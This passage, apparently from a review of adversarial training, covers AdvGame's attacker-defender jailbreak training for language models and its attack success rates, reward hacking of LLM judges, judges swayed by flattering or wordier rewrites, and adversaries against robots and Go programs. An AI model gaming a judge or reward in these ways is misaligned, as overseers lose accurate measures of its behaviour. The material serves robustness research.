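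The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe, related information. The attacker tries to get a real answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. The next table uses made-up scores to show the effect on a harmful request.

| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Hostile attacker's score | AdvGame attacker's score |
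|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hostile attacker gets as much reward when the defender answers with gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer, but the AdvGame attacker gets no reward for gibberish. AdvGame also uses a separate check to reject rewritten requests that change the original's meaning, much as GPT-Red's validity checks reject attacks that break the rules.

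The attacker and defender are separate models, unlike in Self-RedTeam, and the attacker gets no trial runs. For each request, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender gives two replies to each. A third language model, the judge, picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two chosen replies by the attacker's standard to decide which version was the better attack.

A comparison contains no absolute score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to relate comparisons to scores, the probability that reply $y$ beats reply $y'$ depends only on the difference between their hidden scores:

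$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(y'))}}.$$

A difference of 1 between the two scores gives the higher one a 73% chance of winning. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change that chance, so the judge doesn't have to keep its scale consistent from one request to the next. A comparison can also show the attacker which of two failed attacks came closer to succeeding, which a win-or-loss reward can't.

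AdvGame trains both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the comparisons without first turning them into scores. With $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the winning and losing replies to a message $x$, $\pi$ for the defender and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

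where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Minimising it makes the winning reply more likely relative to the losing one. The attacker's loss has the same form, with its two versions of the request in place of the replies. During training, the text comes from copies of the models whose weights are running averages of recent ones, which makes learning more stable.

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first five rows below give the share of attacks that succeeded. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model, while the other three are fixed sets of attacks.

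| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
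| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard, a test of usefulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer with little loss of usefulness. Llama improved on most tests but remained vulnerable to DAN, and it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough convincing requests of this kind, so the defender got little practice at answering them. The AdvGame attacker wrote only readable requests, and AdvGame had no clear advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, which often adds unreadable strings of text.

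The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of AdvGame at a time, using Qwen.

| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
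| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Training the attacker to break the defender helped, but less than using comparisons or averaging the weights. No run compared AdvGame's attacker goals with exactly opposed ones. The closest evidence is a version of AdvGame trained with scores and GRPO, the algorithm Bullwinkel and colleagues used. On Qwen, this version was safer than Self-RedTeam on all three fixed sets. On WildJailbreak, for example, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But this version also used separate models for the two roles, so it is unclear which change made it safer.

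### Do comparisons reduce reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. Paulus and colleagues argue that comparing replies makes this harder. When the judge scored each reply separately, the defender's measured reward was higher than in the full method, but it did worse on safety and usefulness tests. This is consistent with reward hacking, though different judges produced the two reward curves, so they aren't directly comparable.

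The separate scores may also have contained less information. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. Judges that scored each response separately gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, while judges that compared the two declared a tie 2% to 7% of the time. Two replies from one defender to the same message are often similar in quality. If separate scores often tie in AdvGame too, many pairs would teach the models little, and the results would be worse even without any hacking.

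Other runs by Paulus and colleagues give mixed support. Even when comparing replies, a smaller judge gave higher rewards than the usual one, which they see as a possible sign of hacking. With GRPO, switching to comparisons made Qwen safer but noticeably less useful. On Llama, GRPO with separate scores was safer than the full method, with 0.3% of DAN attacks succeeding instead of 42.0%. But the resulting model answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and scored 20.7 instead of 41.0 on Arena-Hard. Scores and comparisons may therefore lead to different balances between safety and usefulness.

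Tripathi and colleagues found that direct comparisons were easier to manipulate than separate scores. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the other one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. A judge that rarely declares a tie can easily fall back on style to decide close cases. The researchers rewrote each response only once, so their results don't show what happens when a model trains against the judge for hundreds of steps. But training would reward any such trick that the attacker or defender found.

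*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes two further problems with comparisons. The order in which a judge reads two responses can change its verdict, and its preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can represent a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model can't fit one. Paulus and colleagues also tested a training method that doesn't assume this model, and on Qwen it produced a model about as safe as the one trained with DPO. In *J1* (2025), which trained judges to reduce the effect of order, the best judge that compared responses was still inconsistent in up to 20% of cases.

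Comparisons can still help train a judge that scores replies separately. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) made pairs out of a small judge's existing training examples and trained it on both formats, which raised its accuracy score by 2.5 points, to 90.4. A judge trained like this might avoid some of the style bias that Tripathi and colleagues found, though an attacker could still learn to exploit its other errors.

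Paulus and colleagues say their result may not hold universally and that better reward models might solve part of the problem. They also changed the judge for the attacker and the defender at once, so the worse results with separate scores could come from a misdirected attacker, a defender that learned to please the judge, or both. Changing only the attacker's judge would show how much the attacker's reward matters.

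## When a better-informed adversary is a worse training partner

If the adversary's reward is the exact negative of the learner's, extra information can't lower what the adversary wins at equilibrium. Let $L(x,y)$ be the learner's average loss when it plays strategy $x$ and the adversary plays $y$. Write $Y$ for the adversary's strategies without the extra information and $Y^+$ for its strategies with it. Every strategy in $Y$ is also in $Y^+$, because the adversary can ignore what it sees. So whatever the learner plays, the best strategy in $Y^+$ does at least as well as the best one in $Y$. The learner picks the $x$ that makes this maximum as small as possible, which gives

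$$\min_x \max_{y\in Y^+} L(x,y) \;\ge\; \min_x \max_{y\in Y} L(x,y).$$

The left side is the value of the game with the extra information, and the right side is the value without it.

*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) warns that the argument that an adversary can just ignore extra information is subtler in a game than for a single decision-maker. The learner may change its own play once it knows what the adversary can see. In a zero-sum game, this can't leave the learner better off than if the adversary lacked the information, because the extra information makes the adversary's best payoff at least as high against every strategy the learner could switch to.

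A designer may also have to choose between two kinds of information, such as a blurred view of the whole state and an exact view of part of it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends a theorem by Pęski that covers this choice. Suppose each player gets a private signal about some hidden fact, and the signals are independent given that fact. A change of signals never hurts the adversary in any zero-sum game if and only if the adversary can recreate its old signal by adding noise to the new one, and the learner's new signal is a noisier version of its old one. If the adversary can't recreate either of two signals from the other, which one is better depends on the game.

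### Games that are not zero-sum

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel use a card game to show how information can hurt a player when the game isn't zero-sum. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, player 2 does best to name the opposite colour, and each gets 3 dollars on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets only 2 dollars.

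Player 1 is worse off even if it alone sees the card, because player 2 then does best to copy its guess. Player 1 would like to promise to ignore the card, but player 2 has no reason to believe a promise that player 1 would gain by breaking. The proof above doesn't apply here because player 2 is maximising its own payoff, not minimising player 1's, so having more strategies to choose from doesn't protect player 1.

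Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) describe a related case in *Value of information in noncooperative games*. In games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move can hurt the second player. Adversaries like those of PAIRED and AdvGame, whose rewards aren't the exact negative of the learner's, could in principle be hurt in the same way.

The theorem also assumes ideal players, and training may not produce them. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) reports a navigation task in which a learning adversary caused collisions at a rate of 0.39 with observations and 0.41 without. Observations gave the adversary no visible advantage, but this is weak evidence because the learner gained them too and the results varied widely.

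### A safe move in matching pennies

Even when information strengthens the adversary, the designer may have reason to withhold it. In a version of matching pennies, the learner has a third option, a safe move that always loses 0.5. If the adversary sees the learner's move before guessing, heads and tails always lose 1, so the learner ends up playing safe every time. If the adversary can't see the move, the learner does best by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

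| Learner's strategy | Loss to a blind opponent | Loss to a seeing opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move (trained against a seeing adversary) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin (trained against a blind adversary) | 0 | 1 |

Seeing the learner's move raises the value of the game to the adversary from 0 to 0.5, in line with the theorem. Whether seeing the move also makes the adversary a better training partner depends on whom the learner meets later. If a share $s$ of opponents can see its move, the fair coin loses $s$ a round on average and the safe move loses 0.5. Playing safe is therefore better only if more than half of the opponents can see the move. If the safe move lost $c$ instead of 0.5, the threshold would be $c$, so a precaution that loses little is worth learning even when few opponents can see the move.

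If the threat model includes any opponent who can see the learner's move, a designer who cares only about the worst case should prefer the safe move, which limits the loss to 0.5. But if no real opponent can see the move, the learner needlessly gives up 0.5 a round by playing safe and gets no practice at randomising.

### Overfitting to one adversary

An adversary with the right information can still be a poor training partner if the learner learns to beat only that adversary. Gleave and colleagues encountered this problem with robot learners that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

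In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It won by lying in contorted positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of matches against this adversary, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. Extra information never hurts an ideal player of a zero-sum game, but seeing the blocker's position hurt this runner against the adversary.

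Gleave and colleagues then retrained one runner against only the adversary and another against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each match. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10% against both. But the first runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker, and the ordinary blocker's win rate against the second rose by nine percentage points, to 57%. New adversaries trained against the two runners won at least as often as the original adversary had before the retraining.

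Repeating the cycle may not solve the problem, because alternating training can keep returning to the same strategies, as it did in matching pennies. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore search for a Nash equilibrium directly, using a method they prove eventually converges.

### Population-based training

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that learners were meeting too few kinds of adversary. In their version of population-based training, the learner played $n$ opponents that trained alongside it and differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the learner, so the method took $n+1$ times as much computation as self-play.

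The measure of robustness was how long a new adversary had to train before it beat the finished learner. The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat learners that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as long to beat learners that had trained with 80 opponents. This gain was modest for about 80 times the computation, and adversaries that kept training eventually beat these learners too, on average.

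In the second game, Simple Push, two opponents were enough, and populations of up to 16 brought no clear benefit over that. Czempin and Gleave think the game has only a handful of high-level strategies. They couldn't find any successful adversaries in it until they added a channel through which the players could send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An ideal learner would ignore these messages, but a trained network may not, and the channel gave the adversary a way to confuse it.

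Recent work has found similar limits. *DiffFP* (2025) lists extra computation, sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned, and diminishing returns from larger populations as drawbacks of the approach. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training, where a large population of agents with different objectives play one another, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly train a best response to a mixture of earlier policies. Both generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained by single-player reinforcement learning, but a freshly trained adversary still learned to beat every policy more than half the time.

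Ordinary self-play is sometimes better than more elaborate training. *GARIP* (2026) pulls each player towards a running average of its past play, and tests the result against newly trained adversaries. The averaging helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles. In a board game without such cycling, ordinary self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, and new adversaries won only 25% of games against it.

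In simulated driving, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) found that learners often did well against the adversary they trained with but worse against unfamiliar ones. Training against an adversary that kept searching for new kinds of failure narrowed the gap.

Overfitting is easy to miss if the test adversaries are weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested each learner against more than 2,300 trained adversaries of three types, while earlier studies had used as few as 30. The training settings that produced the strongest adversaries mostly differed from one defence to another. A designer who reuses adversaries tuned on an old learner may therefore overestimate how robust a new one is.

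### Hardening Go programs

Go should be a favourable setting for robustness, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the best programs are far stronger than people. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in each game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo but lost to amateurs. The best-known adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

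*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this kind of attack. The adversaries could run the learner's network on any position to predict its replies while planning, but couldn't read its weights.

KataGo's developer had created the first defence by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to check whether KataGo's network design caused the vulnerability.

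The original adversary rarely beat any of these programs. The table shows how they did against adversaries they hadn't trained with. More search makes a program stronger, and 64 steps per move are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
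| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row took 6% as much computation to train as the program it beat, and the one in the third row took less than 5%. The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack when it searched more. The adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps won only 4% when it searched 4,096.

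The adversary in the first row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. All the others used variations on the ring. The variations look minor to people, who can defend against each about equally well, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against another.

These adversaries all had the same kind of access to the learner, so a mismatch of information can't explain the failures. Tseng and colleagues point to too little variety in the attacks and poor generalisation from one attack to another. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, including latent adversarial training, which would give the adversary more access to the learner. A better-informed adversary might be the better partner here, because the learner could practise against many more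 attacks.

More recent work on network design leaves the question open. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined two types of network layer and cut the original adversary's chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 stored games. The programs Tseng and colleagues tested had also resisted the original adversary before losing to new ones.

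Language models need the same kind of test. Retraining GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, for example, would be a harder test than the one Wallace and colleagues ran.

### Transfer between levels of information

As the fair coin example shows, a learner that is robust against blind opponents isn't necessarily robust against opponents that can see. A learner that is robust against more informed opponents is also robust against less informed ones, but this robustness may lower its payoff, as the safe move does.

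Whether more information makes an adversary a better training partner depends on how the adversary uses it. Some adversaries use it only to find an attack, such as a sentence that misleads a language model, and the learner needs to resist that attack no matter who finds it. But in matching pennies, an adversary that sees the learner's coin can react to it in a way that an opponent who can't see it could not, and the learner gives something up to guard against this.

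Most of the evidence is about information that helps the adversary find attacks. The graders that Zhong and colleagues hardened against hackers with access to the code also resisted hackers without it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained image classifiers against white-box attacks, then tested them on images altered using a different network, as an attacker without access to the classifier might do. One classifier still labelled about 85% of the images correctly.

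Robustness to one type of attack can also carry over to others. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the adversary sees the true state and alters what the learner sees. Learners trained against it also resisted other strong attacks.

There is less evidence on whether training against less informed adversaries helps against more informed ones. Self-RedTeam's defender trained against an attacker that saw none of its replies, and this helped much more against one reply-reading attacker than against another. A fuller experiment would train learners against adversaries with different levels of information, then test each learner against newly trained adversaries at every level. No such experiment seems to have been published.

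### Comparing the remedies

A designer who is unsure how much information to give the adversary has at least four options, and researchers have tested only two directly.

| Remedy | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the threat model | Tested | Robot and Go learners resisted known adversaries but lost to new ones with the same access |
| Give the adversary more access than real opponents have | Tested | Large gains for benchmark graders, uncertain gains for simulated robots |
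| Mix informed and uninformed adversaries | Proposal | Tests have mixed opponents with equal access |
| Release information in stages | Proposal | Tests have raised the adversary's strength in stages |

Matching the threat model gives the right worst-case answer in the safe-move game, as long as the designer knows what opponents will see. What they see can change after deployment, for example if someone leaks the learner's weights. The results in Go show that the adversaries also need to be varied.

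Letting the adversary observe more than the threat model assumes protects against such surprises. This should do little harm when the extra information only helps the adversary find attacks that less-informed opponents could also use. When the information lets the adversary react in ways those opponents could not, it can make the learner too cautious.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit that might reduce this problem, although it limits the adversary's strength and not its information. Under any attack, the learner must still be able to exceed its best possible score under the worst attack by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between that score and its best possible score without attacks. If those scores are 0 and 10, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 means that a score of at least 3 must remain possible. In a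 small grid world, a learner trained with a standard robust method avoided the path to the goal, while one trained with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal. In larger experiments, intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave better results than attacks of fixed or random strength.

Mixing informed and uninformed adversaries should help most when the learner can work out which kind it is facing. Suppose the learner in the safe-move game tosses a fair coin until it has lost five more rounds than it has won, then plays safe for the rest of a 25-round match. It loses at most 0.6 a round to an informed opponent. It also loses about 0.07 a round on average to an uninformed one, because bad luck sometimes makes it play safe unnecessarily. If half of its opponents are informed, it loses about 0.34 a round, compared with 0.5 if it always plays safe or always tosses the coin.

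Training against only one kind of adversary would not teach the learner this rule, because always playing safe is better against seeing opponents and always tossing the coin is better against blind ones. A learner without memory can't use the rule, so it will settle on whichever fixed strategy works better against the training mixture. That mixture should therefore match the opponents the learner will meet.

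Releasing information to the adversary in stages could help if a fully informed adversary would beat a new learner so badly that the learner would learn nothing, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between training and deployment. Suppose the adversary in the safe-move game sees the coin in a growing share of rounds. The learner keeps tossing the coin until that share passes one half, then switches to the safe move, just as it would have if the adversary had seen every coin from the start.

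The closest tests have varied the adversary's strength. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tried making the adversary gradually more harmful to a simulated HalfCheetah. In the hopper experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the learner that faced a hostile adversary still failed, even though the adversary started weak.
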